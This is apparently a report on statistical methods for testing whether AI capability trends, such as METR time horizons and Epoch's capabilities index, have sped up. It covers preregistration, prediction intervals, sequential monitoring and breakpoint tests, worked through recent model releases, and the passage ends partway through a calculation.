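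Analysts should refit the trend on fixed calendar dates. METR added models to its page on twelve dates in the year to 8 May 2026. If an analyst tested for a change after each update, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 46%, though the real figure would be lower because each test reuses most of the same data. With two fixed dates a year, that chance cannot exceed 10%. Fixed dates also remove the upward bias that comes from refitting only after impressive releases, because the latest model in the window will sometimes be impressive and sometimes not.

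### A sample registration

An analyst could have posted the following text on 30 January 2026, the day after METR published Time Horizon 1.1.

> We registered this plan on 30 January 2026. We ask whether METR's time horizons will grow faster or slower than they have since 2023. We use the 50% horizons from Time Horizon 1.1, as published on 29 January, for every public model that set a record on its release date. The window starts on 1 January 2023 because METR has not re-measured any earlier model. We fit a least-squares line to log₂(horizon) and freeze it. We will report a change if at least four models set records in the next twelve months and their horizons are, on average, more than one doubling above or below the line. We update the published doubling time only on 1 January and 1 July. If METR corrects or replaces the suite, we will refit the line to new estimates for the same models.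 If fewer than five of those models have new estimates, we will end the test as undecided. If a model's horizon is beyond the range the suite can measure reliably, we will wait for the next suite to include it. We have already seen all estimates to date and the trends from 2019, 2023 and 2024. We will list every deviation from this plan.

The plan would have needed its clause on corrections within five weeks, when METR fixed the curve-fitting mistake. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so comparing corrected new models with an uncorrected line would have created a gap of about a third of the threshold.

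The clause on the suite's range would have mattered even more. At one doubling every 131 days, a line through Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 16 hours, the limit of the suite's reliable range, in June 2026, less than five months into a twelve-month test. Dropping longer horizons would remove the models most likely to show an acceleration. Recording them as exactly 16 hours would create a false slowdown once the line had passed that level. Setting them aside until a harder suite can measure them avoids both errors, but the result may be "undecided". A careful analyst would have checked in January whether the suite could measure new models for the whole year, since METR had already said it contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

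### Registering after seeing most of the data

Anyone who follows AI closely and registers an analysis plan for 2023 to 2025 already knows how those years turned out. Psychologists who reanalyze old datasets have the same difficulty. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, wrote a ten-question template for such cases. Like an ordinary registration, most of the questions cover the hypothesis, the exclusions, the statistical model, and what would confirm or refute the claim. The others are about whether anyone has already explored the data, whether the analyst has tried the method on part of it, what the analyst knows that bears on the hypothesis, and when each step took place.

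Mertens and Krypotos count any further analysis of a dataset as exploratory if researchers have explored it before, so it can suggest a hypothesis but can't test one. In the sample registration, the doubling time since 2023 is therefore only a description, and the test applies to models released after 30 January 2026. The registration also lists the trends the analyst had already seen, so readers can see that the analyst knew a 2024 start would give a faster rate.

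In other fields, it is sometimes possible to hide existing data from the people who will analyze them. *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* proposes that whoever controls a dataset should first release only part of it. The researcher writes an analysis script using that part, deposits it in a public registry, and then receives the rest. This wouldn't work for old AI models, because everyone has seen their results. Switching to a less familiar benchmark doesn't help much, because a model with a long time horizon usually scores well on other benchmarks too. The nearest equivalent is to deposit a plan after a model's release but before METR's estimate, which takes at least a week or two. That is better than writing the plan afterwards, but early users will already have shared impressions that could influence it.

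Analysts can still test their code on simulated data. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* recommends including a mock dataset and analysis code in the registration. An analyst who ran the code on simulated time horizons would discover that "the latest record" is ambiguous when two models come out on the same day, or that the plan doesn't cover a month with no releases.

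Researchers will sometimes need to change the plan because of events they didn't foresee. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* notes that a deviation can improve a study, as long as the researchers report it so that readers can judge how risky the test still was. For a trend, the clearest report gives the result under the original plan first, then the result under the changed plan, with the date of the change and the reason for it. If METR had already published a result for a surprising model by that date, readers should treat the result under the changed plan as exploratory.

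### Does registration change results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials from before 2000 had registered its main outcome in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit. All 25 trials from 2000 onwards had registered theirs, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

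Registration arrived for every trial at about the same time, so the data cannot separate its effect from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations, such as a drop in placebo comparisons (64% of later trials compared a drug with a placebo, against 60% of earlier ones). They could not rule out that better routine care had made new treatments harder to prove useful, and they say their study cannot show cause.

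A second count from the same trials is more relevant to choosing a window, and it doesn't depend on what else changed in 2000. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to name the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in about half the trials.

In psychology, however, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) did not find that pre-registered studies reported fewer positive results. The researchers had expected to find this when they compared 193 pre-registered studies with 193 related studies that were not pre-registered.

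One possible reason is that many researchers didn't follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies that *Psychological Science* published with a pre-registration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plan completely, and another disclosed every departure. The other 24 didn't disclose all their departures, and nine of those disclosed none.

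Medical researchers also depart from their plans, despite more practice and stricter rules. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* pooled earlier checks and found that the published main outcome differed from the registered one in a median of 31% of trials, with wide variation between checks. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found a mismatch in 130 of 389 trials (33%). *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found one in 76 of 285 trials (27%) in stomach and liver journals. The most common mismatch in those journals, in 32 of the 76 trials, was measuring the outcome at a different time from the one registered. Moving the end of an AI trend's window would be a very similar change.

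Registration is still useful despite these figures. Reviewers could count the departures only because the original plans were public. But registration gives little protection if nobody compares the plan with the final chart, and an AI trend has no journal editor to do this. A short plan with exact dates and a published script at least makes the check quick.

### Can registration rescue a poor model?

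Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that researchers expect too much from preregistration. A test is informative only if its statistical model matches the theory being tested, and fixing the analysis in advance doesn't improve a weak match. They also see little reason to expect that writing a registration will lead researchers to better theories.

This objection applies to AI trends. An analyst in mid-2023 might have registered a straight line on time horizons, with GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes as its latest point. The next models would have quickly crossed the easy range that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, and landed above the line. The analyst could have followed the plan exactly and still reported an acceleration that came partly from the measuring scale. No theory requires time horizons to double at a constant rate, so a departure from the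 line isn't enough to show what caused it.

The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied on the blog Bayesian Spectacles in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, named after the paper's original title. He accepted almost all of the paper's main arguments but not its conclusion. He argued that strong theory would ideally leave researchers little room to choose their analysis, but that in reality they need a barrier between the analyst and the data, and registration is a practical way to build one. Donkin and Szollosi answered in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that by "redundant" they had meant only that registration is not a sign of good science.

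The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, and both are right about AI trends. Weak theory leaves the analyst many defensible windows, which makes it more valuable to commit to one in advance, but it also limits what the result can mean. In *New paper: The benefits of preregistration and Registered Reports*, Lakens (2024) describes registration as a way for others to judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a false claim. On that view, readers can use a registered plan to recognize a weak test as well as a strong one. Readers of the 2023 plan, for example, would see at once that it relied on a straight line.

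An analyst can act on the objection by registering two versions of the test, one on the logarithm of human time and one on a scale adjusted for how hard the tasks are for AI. If only the first shows a change, the choice of scale is the more likely explanation.

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration makes it harder to search for a significant result, but argues that it doesn't change scientists' incentives. A forecaster who wants attention could register five start dates in five places and later publicize the one that predicted the next surprise. If all five were in one public registry, anyone who looked up the other four could discover this.

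## Testing a new release against the trend already on record

Under a plan like the sample registration, an analyst may wait a year before reporting anything, but people will want to judge each new model as soon as it comes out. To do that, the analyst needs to know how far from the trend line a model could land if the trend had not changed.

### The expected range for the next model

A prediction interval gives that range. For a straight line fitted to log₂(horizon), the 95% interval for the next model is:

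predicted log₂(horizon) ± q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (T − m)² / Σ(t − m)²)

n is the number of models in the fit, and s is their typical distance from the line, calculated by dividing the sum of the squared gaps by n − 2 and taking the square root. T is the new model's release date, t is the release date of each earlier model, and m is the average of those earlier dates. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution. It is 2.31 for ten models and falls towards 1.96 as n grows.

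The three terms under the root represent separate sources of error. The 1 represents the new model's scatter around the trend line, which would remain even if the analyst knew the true line. The 1/n reflects uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term reflects uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

Suppose ten records were released two months apart, in months 0 to 18, with a scatter of half a doubling around the trend line. Their average date is month 9, and the squared distances from it add up to 330. For a model released in month 20, the square root of 1 + 1/10 + 11²/330 is 1.21. With a t-value of 2.31, the 95% prediction interval is 2.31 × 0.5 × 1.21, or 1.4 doublings either way. If the line predicts a time horizon of 8 hours, anything from 3 to 21 hours is consistent with an unchanged trend.

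Plotting software often shades a narrower band, calculated without the 1 under the root. That band shows where the trend line itself could plausibly run, here from 4.6 to 13.8 hours, so it is the wrong band for judging a single model. Even if the trend held perfectly steady, about 23% of new models would fall outside it. More data makes the problem worse, because the band narrows while individual models scatter as much as before. With forty records, it would exclude more than half of all new models.

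The formula also assumes that the new measurement is about as precise as the old ones. If it is less precise, the analyst should add the extra error:

total error² = s² × (1 + 1/n + (T − m)² / Σ(t − m)²) + u_new² − u_old²

The u terms are the standard errors of the new measurement and of a typical old one, in doublings. The old one is subtracted because s already includes it. For a published 95% interval, the standard error is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit, divided by 3.92. The intervals that METR (2026) published in January give roughly half a doubling for most record-setting models. Claude Opus 4.6's interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, gives 0.93 doublings. That error widens the range in the example from 3–21 hours to roughly 1.6–39 hours.

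This calculation is approximate. Opus 4.6's interval is lopsided, extending 1.2 doublings below the estimate of 12 hours and 2.5 above it. The lower side is what mainly matters for testing whether the model is above the trend, and it implies a standard error of about 0.6 doublings. But the published intervals treat the human task times as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler.

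### What one surprising model can show

A model outside the prediction interval is evidence that something unusual happened, which may have been luck, a level shift or a slope change. One point is not enough to tell these apart, because a line through it can have any slope.

Suppose a model lands one doubling above a trend that doubles every six months, and the whole gain is real. Two months later, the further gain would be a third of a doubling at the old rate and two thirds at twice that rate. The difference is smaller than the ordinary scatter of half a doubling, but after six months it would be a full doubling.

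The table shows how often an analyst would be wrong if they chose the explanation that better fits the later releases. It assumes that there is a release every two months and that the old rate is known exactly.

| Further releases | Wrong choice if the size of the jump is known | Wrong choice if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 11% | 32% |
| 4 | 3% | 23% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 8% |
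| 7 | under 0.1% | 4% |

The right-hand column is more realistic. The surprising model was probably somewhat lucky, so the analyst should estimate the new level from later models only. It then takes seven more releases, or 14 months, to bring the error below 5%, or eight releases if the old rate comes from only ten records. A smaller acceleration is much harder to recognize. If the rate rose by a third, the analyst would need 14 more releases, which would take more than two years.

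Luck is easier to rule out. If the whole surprise was luck, later models should return to the old trend line, and three of them are enough to distinguish luck from a lasting jump of one doubling, with an error rate of about 4%. However, the analyst has to include models that don't set records. After a lucky record one doubling above the trend, ordinary models need about six months to catch up, and until then only other lucky models can set records. A chart of records alone would therefore make the jump look more lasting than it was.

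### Testing every release

If an analyst runs a 5% test on every release, the risk of at least one false alarm after k independent tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

| Releases tested | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

METR added about 18 models to its time-horizon page in the year to 8 May 2026, so someone who tested every addition would reach twenty tests in little more than a year. Someone who tested only record-setting models, at one every two months, would take 20 months to reach ten. If only surprisingly good models count as alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to 22% for ten releases and 40% for twenty.

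These tests are not independent, because a fitted line that is too low makes every new model look too good. In the ten-record example, the errors for the first two new models have a correlation of about 0.35. The true chance of a false alarm is therefore lower than the figures in the table, though still well above 5%.

A standard test for a break in an economic relationship is designed to be used once, on a fixed dataset. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, showed that an economist who repeats the test with every new observation is certain to eventually report a break that never happened. They proposed two monitoring procedures that limit the total chance of a false alarm. The fluctuation procedure tracks how far the estimated coefficients move from their original values, and the CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure adds up the forecast errors.

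For an AI trend, the CUSUM works as follows. Before each release, the analyst predicts the model's horizon from the data so far. Afterwards, they divide the error by its expected size and add it to a running total. Lucky and unlucky errors tend to cancel, while a lasting change pushes the total steadily in one direction. The analyst reports a change only if the total crosses a boundary that widens over time. One boundary that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however long the monitoring lasts, is:

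|running total| > √((n + k) × (6 + ln((n + k)/n)))

Here n is the number of records in the original fit and k is the number of new ones. The guarantee assumes normally distributed errors whose usual size is known. With ten original records, the limit is 8.2 after one new release, 9.8 after five and 11.6 after ten. To cross it alone, one release would have to beat the forecast by an implausibly large 8.2 times the expected error, but ten releases that each beat it by 1.2 times the expected error would be enough.

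A simpler method is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. An analyst who expects to test ten releases would test each at 0.5%, which keeps the total risk at or below 5% even if the tests are correlated. If there is no planned end, the analyst can allow 2.5% for the first year, 1.25% for the second, and halve the allowance each year after that.

Both methods make real changes harder to detect. In the ten-record example, a 0.5% test widens the range for the next model from 3–21 hours to 1.6–40 hours. The chance of flagging a model whose true level is one doubling above the trend falls from about 30% to 7%.

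The next table shows how many releases after the rate change it takes for each method to have raised an alarm at least half the time. The old trend is again known exactly, with a doubling time of six months and a scatter of half a doubling.

| Method | False alarms in 10 releases | Rate doubles | Rate rises by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test on each release | 40% | 3rd release | 6th |
| 0.5% test on each release | 5% | 4th | 9th |
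| CUSUM with the boundary above | at most 5% | 5th | 10th |

If the rate of progress has doubled, the stricter test takes two to four months longer to detect it than the 5% test. That delay seems reasonable for an analyst who is about to publish a claim that AI progress has sped up. It may be too long for someone deciding whether to look more closely at a new model, since a false alarm would waste only a few days' work. The same analyst could use the 5% test to decide when to investigate and the stricter test to decide when to announce a change.

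The CUSUM's main advantage over dividing the 5% is that it doesn't need a planned end. But it can be slow to detect a change that comes late, when the boundary is already wide. Chu and colleagues found that the delay depends on the size and timing of the change and on how noisy the data are.

Monitoring several measures together may shorten the delay. In the simulations in *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* (Groen, Kapetanios and Price, 2009), monitoring several series at once generally detected breaks better than monitoring one. METR's time horizons and the ECI could be two such series, but they measure many of the same models, so one unusual release can move both.

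### Epoch AI's test on simulated data

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly an analyst could detect a doubling in the rate of progress on the scale that underlies the ECI. They simulated models whose capability rose by 0.55 units a year until a set date and twice as fast afterwards. A typical run had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each model took a random quarter of them. They estimated every model's capability from these scores, fitted two straight lines with a breakpoint determined from the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set factor.

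With moderate noise and every model affected, the doubling was detected within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

Lower noise helps explain why this is so much faster than the six to ten months in the previous table. The paper's example uses normally distributed scatter of 0.05 units, or about one month of progress at the old rate, while half a doubling on a six-month trend is three months of progress. The simulation also included about 60 models a year, although the detection step focused on those at the frontier.

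The method's speed came with frequent false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If there is a 10% chance that the rate of progress has doubled, and the method always detects a doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. In a shorter summary, Epoch AI describes the detection as reliable but leaves out the false-alarm rate.

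### Claude Opus 4.6 and the forecast for 2026

On 14 January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra posted a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 when it fixed a curve-fitting mistake.

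METR's January announcement gives Time Horizon 1.1 estimates for seven record-setting models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A line through them has a doubling time of 131 days and predicts 7 hours at Opus 4.6's release date. Opus 4.6's result was 0.8 doublings above the line. But the seven models scatter around the line by almost a full doubling, so the result is well within the 95% prediction interval of 0.9 to 54 hours, even before allowing for the new model's larger measurement error.

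A shorter window doesn't change this conclusion. The last four records lie much closer to the line fitted to them, which predicts 9 hours, but four points constrain the slope so weakly that the interval still runs from 1.9 to 42 hours. With either window, a model would have needed a horizon of more than 40 hours to count as above the trend. The suite is reliable only up to 16 hours, so it could not have shown that Opus 4.6 was above the trend, however good the model was.

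Measurement error may also explain much of the apparent surprise. Errors in the human task times tend to exaggerate the longest horizons. When METR tried to correct for them, it got 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, very close to what the seven-model line predicts, but the correction is highly uncertain. The model also did far better than its predecessor on a few public optimization tasks, and on one of them its success rate went from zero to 100%.

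Even so, Cotra had good reason to raise the forecast. Starting from 12 hours in February, a horizon of 24 hours in December would mean only one doubling in almost 11 months, much slower than any of METR's published trends. How far to raise it depends on what Opus 4.6 represented:

| What happened in February | Horizon on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Luck, with one doubling every 196.5 days from Opus 4.5 | 22 hours |
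| A lasting jump, then one doubling every 196.5 days | 38 hours |
| A lasting jump, then one every 130.8 days | 69 hours |
| A lasting jump, then one every 88.6 days | 157 hours |

In March, Cotra guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. Reaching that from 12 hours requires a doubling about every 108 days, so a jump alone would not be enough. The faster rate came mostly from data already available in January. Cotra calculated afterwards that the trend since 2024 had implied 43 hours by December and the trend within 2025 had implied 54, both above the original 80th percentile. Cotra concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven, which may be right, but Cotra chose that start date after a surprise.

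Cotra had other evidence too. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them on every attempt. AI agents had also completed some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. These results are good reasons to expect long horizons, but weak evidence on whether the growth rate had changed.

Other forecasters revised their estimates at about the same time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo had cut the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. They attributed the cuts partly to new models, but also to the faster trend on METR's new task suite and further analysis of existing data.

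By 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. This is close to Cotra's January median and far below 100 hours, but the tasks are different, so it doesn't settle which forecast was better. Combining results from the two task suites would also make progress look far too slow. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is little more than one doubling in nine months, while METR estimated in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

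### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking skills

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, similar to the ECI. Most of them measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

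Both intervals exclude zero. If the lower half of each interval is roughly normal, Mythos Preview is 2.9 standard errors above the trend and GPT-5.5 is 2.5. A test that corrects for repeated testing by dividing a 5% error rate among ten releases requires 2.8, so only Mythos Preview passes, and narrowly. The evidence is weaker if the intervals leave out the usual scatter of new models around the trend line.

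The number of months a model is ahead of the trend also depends on the window, because an analyst calculates it by dividing the model's height above the trend line by the line's slope. A later start date that gave a steeper line would therefore make the same score look fewer months ahead.

There are good reasons to think the jump was real. After Anthropic made its claim, two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, became available, and Mythos Preview did very well on both. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a step up over earlier models, on a trend that was already rising quickly. However, its tests are part of Epoch AI's index, so its finding overlaps with the index's.

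The size of the surprise depended heavily on which version of the model evaluators tested. The version released to Anthropic's partners in April was seven months ahead of the trend. Some evaluators had tested a much weaker early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development), which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. An analyst with only those results would have found a much smaller surprise.

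Evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret than evidence about exploiting them. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. A trend can show a change in ability only if the effort behind each data point stays roughly the same.

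Claude Mythos 5, released in June, two months after Mythos Preview, provides a first hint about whether the rate of progress changed. It was modestly better on cybersecurity tests. On one benchmark of complete attacks, its success rate was 36.7%, up from 29.2%. This fits a one-off jump followed by two months of progress at the old rate. But one release can't rule out a doubled rate, which would have added only about two more months' worth of progress at the old rate.

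## Testing for a breakpoint that was found by searching

Many claims that AI progress has sped up are based on a finished chart, with no forecast recorded beforehand. An analyst tries many possible breakpoints, keeps the date at which the trend bends most sharply, and tests whether that bend is statistically significant. The ordinary test gives far too many false alarms here because it doesn't account for the search. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, econometricians worked out how to correct for this. Epoch AI's finding that its index began to rise faster in April 2024 is a good case for applying the correction because Epoch published enough detail to check the finding.

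### A date chosen in advance

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published what became the standard test for a change at a known date. The analyst fits one line to all the data and adds up the squared vertical gaps, which gives S₀. They then fit a model in which the trend can change at the chosen date, which gives a smaller sum, S₁. The test compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

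F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] / [S₁ / (n − m)]

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of coefficients that can change, and m is the number of coefficients in the larger model. A hinge at a known date has k = 1 and m = 3 (the starting height, the first slope and the change in slope). Two separate lines have k = 2 and m = 4.

A more flexible model always fits at least as well, so S₁ is usually a little smaller than S₀ even on a steady trend. For a hinge on such a trend, F averages about 1, and with plenty of data it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 17 data points, that threshold rises to 4.60.

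These limits hold only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the data. Hansen (1992) warned that someone who plots the series first may pick a date that suggests a change when none occurred. Choosing the date of a famous event doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Economists link the oil shock of 1974 to a slowdown in growth, but they know about the slowdown because they saw it happen, so 1974 is not a date chosen without looking at the data.

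### Why a searched date breaks the ordinary test

The analyst cannot account for the breakpoint by counting it as one more coefficient, because the date of a change has no meaning if there was no change. On a steady trend, the two lines of a hinge have the same slope, so every breakpoint describes the trend equally well.

Standard theory assumes that each coefficient has a true value and that its estimate gets closer to that value as data accumulate. If the trend is steady, the breakpoint has no true value, so the search picks the point where noise bends the series most, however much data there is.

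The statistician Robert Davies studied this general problem in papers from 1977 and 1987. *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended the results to linear models in which the analyst has to estimate the size of the noise, as is always true of AI trends.

In 1960, the economist Richard Quandt proposed the maximum test, which runs the test at every candidate date and reports the largest result. According to Hansen, economists made little use of it because nobody knew how large the maximum would be by chance. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked this out for a wide class of models and published a table of critical values, the levels the statistic must exceed. In a correction with the same title, Andrews (2003) recalculated the table with 100,000 simulations.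 The original values for eight coefficients had been too small, so a nominal 5% test had a false-alarm rate of 8.4%.

For a change in one coefficient, the corrected 5% values are:

| Dates searched | Critical value |
|---|---|
| One date, chosen in advance | 3.84 |
| Middle 40% of the series | 7.47 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 |
| Middle 80% | 9.11 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 |

Searching just the middle 40% of the dates almost doubles the critical value. Widening the search further raises it by less, because the tests at the extra dates use mostly the same data.

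The table leaves out breakpoints near the ends of the series because a breakpoint just before the last model leaves only one point to determine the new slope, so the line can fit that point exactly. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends searching only the middle 70% of the series, but notes that the test then has little power to detect a change near the end, the period that matters most to a forecaster.

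Andrews devised a separate test for a break in the most recent observations. It measures how badly the last few points fit the trend and compares this with every earlier run of the same length. With 14 older records and three new ones, there are only 12 earlier runs. The p-value therefore moves in steps of about eight percentage points and falls below 5% only if the newest three fit worse than all 12.

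### More than one break

A search for a single breakpoint can also miss real changes. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed tests for several breaks at unknown dates, including when one error is correlated with the next. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that a one-break test has particular trouble when a series changes and later returns to its original behavior. They recommend starting with a double maximum test, which takes the largest result across possible break dates and numbers of breaks, up to a set number of breaks.

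Finding breaks one at a time is often acceptable, but Casini and Perron report that this can fail for changes in the slope of a linear trend. An analyst who suspects two bends in an AI trend should therefore search for both dates together. With 17 records, an ordinary computer can try every combination. The harder problem is that two bends leave only about six records per segment.

### A hinge needs its own threshold

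Andrews's critical values do not apply to a hinge in a time trend. His theory assumes that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the series, but release dates only increase. Hansen excluded trends from his 1992 paper for this reason and said they needed different theory.

The two lines of a hinge meet at the breakpoint, so moving it by a month barely changes the fitted curve, and neighboring dates give very similar test results. Searching for a hinge therefore involves fewer independent tries than searching for a sudden jump, and its threshold should be lower.

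Davies's approach gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. For a two-sided test that reports a change whenever the square root of F exceeds c:

false-alarm rate ≤ 2(1 − Φ(c)) + (L/π) × exp(−c²/2)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the ordinary false-alarm rate for a single date. The second allows for the chance that the statistic crosses c somewhere else as the breakpoint moves through the series. L measures how much the statistic can vary during the search.

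To find L, suppose that the records are evenly spaced and their errors are independent and equally large. When the breakpoint is a fraction u of the way through the series, the statistic changes at a rate of √3 / (2u(1 − u)). The rate is lowest in the middle and rises towards the ends, where a few models determine one of the slopes. Adding it up from u = 0.1 to u = 0.9 gives:

L = √3 × ln 9 = 3.81

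At c = 1.96, the first term is 5% and the second is 17.8%, so a nominal 5% test can give false alarms up to about 23% of the time. That is about the rate for five independent tests, even if the computer tries thousands of dates. To bring the rate back to 5%, c has to rise to 2.60, so F has to exceed 6.8 instead of 3.84. Andrews's threshold of 9.11 would be too strict.

That calculation assumes enough data to know the size of the noise. With few records, the same reasoning gives:

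corrected p ≤ p₁ + (L/π) × (S₁/S₀)^((n − 4)/2)

Here p₁ is the p-value Chow's test would give if the date had been known. With 17 records, F has to exceed about 9.5, more than twice the usual threshold of 4.60.

### Simulating the search

An analyst can avoid most of this theory by running the same search on artificial data that contain no break. The method has five steps:

1. Fit one straight line to the real series and keep the errors around it.
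2. Create a fake series by adding new random errors to the line, on the real release dates.
3. Search the fake series for the best breakpoint, using exactly the same code and range of dates, and record the largest F.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
5. Calculate the share of fake series whose largest F is at least as big as the real one. This share is the p-value.

If the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally large, the height, slope and scatter of the original line don't affect the answer, so the analyst needs only the release dates and can run the search on pure noise. With 10,000 fake series, a p-value near 0.04 is accurate to within about 0.004.

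Cancer researchers use this method routinely. The National Cancer Institute's *Joinpoint Trend Analysis Software*, which looks for changes in cancer rate trends, uses a version that shuffles the real errors instead of drawing new ones. According to the institute's *Permutation Test Details*, the program adds the shuffled errors back to the simpler model's predictions, refits both models, and checks how often the more complicated one improves the fit as much as it did on the real data.

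A breakpoint that looks statistically significant can stop being so after correcting for the search. In *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, Hansen (2015) tested the claim that economic growth slows once government debt passes a certain level. In 218 years of American data, the best-fitting threshold was a debt of 43.8% of GDP, with a test statistic of 5.66. The p-value would have been about 0.02 if he had chosen that threshold in advance, but it was 0.15 when he used 10,000 simulations to account for the search.

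Simulation can still be necessary with a large sample. In a 2012 lecture, Hansen searched for a break in a seven-coefficient model of American economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Andrews's critical values gave a p-value of 0.008, but a simulation based on the actual data gave 0.106.

### Making the fake data realistic

Step 2 is where most of the judgment lies, because AI records differ from random scatter around a line in several ways.

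Some models' scores are much less certain than others'. Shuffling the errors would spread the large errors of poorly measured early models across the whole series. Hansen's kink test instead multiplies each model's own error by a random number, so noisy periods stay noisy. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that a similar method worked well across a wide range of simulated economic series, including ones where Andrews's critical values performed poorly.

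Errors may also be correlated from one record to the next, since successive models run on the same benchmarks. To include this, the analyst sets each fake error equal to a fraction ρ of the previous one plus fresh noise. Choosing ρ is difficult because a real bend leaves long runs of errors on the same side of a straight line, which looks like correlation. A hinge can also bend to fit correlated errors, which hides real correlation. It is safest to estimate ρ from both the straight-line and hinge fits and report both results.

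If the trend counts only record-setting models, the simulation should generate a score for every model in the dataset, including those behind the frontier, and then keep the ones that set a record. Epoch's dataset has 7 models from 2022 and 55 from 2025, and noise tends to inflate the highest of 55 scores more than the highest of 7. If the noise had a standard deviation of two points and every model had an equal chance of leading, the increase in the number of models would by itself raise the top score by about 1.9 points. The real effect is probably smaller because most models are well behind the leader.

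The simulation should also include the choice of start date. An analyst who would have accepted a start in either 2021 or 2023 should run the search from both dates on every series, real and fake. F values from windows with different numbers of records aren't directly comparable, so the analyst should convert each one to a p-value and keep the smaller p-value for each series. The analyst can then compare the real series' p-value with those from the fake series. The same method works for a choice between two indices or two rules about which models count.

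### Epoch AI's breakpoint in April 2024

In its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI fitted a hinge to the 17 models that had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index since December 2021. It tried 5,000 candidate breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best fit had a breakpoint on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after.

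To judge whether the hinge was worth its extra complexity, Epoch used two standard scores, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both scores fall as the fit improves and rise with each added coefficient, so lower is better. The model with the hinge had an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 48.8 and 50.4 for the model without it. Epoch did not report a p-value corrected for the breakpoint search, but the AIC figures are enough to calculate one.

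For a least-squares fit, AIC is n × ln(S/n) plus two for each coefficient. Epoch counted two coefficients for the line and four for the hinge, including the date. Without those penalties, the scores are 44.8 and 35.6, so:

S₀/S₁ = exp((44.8 − 35.6) / 17) = 1.72

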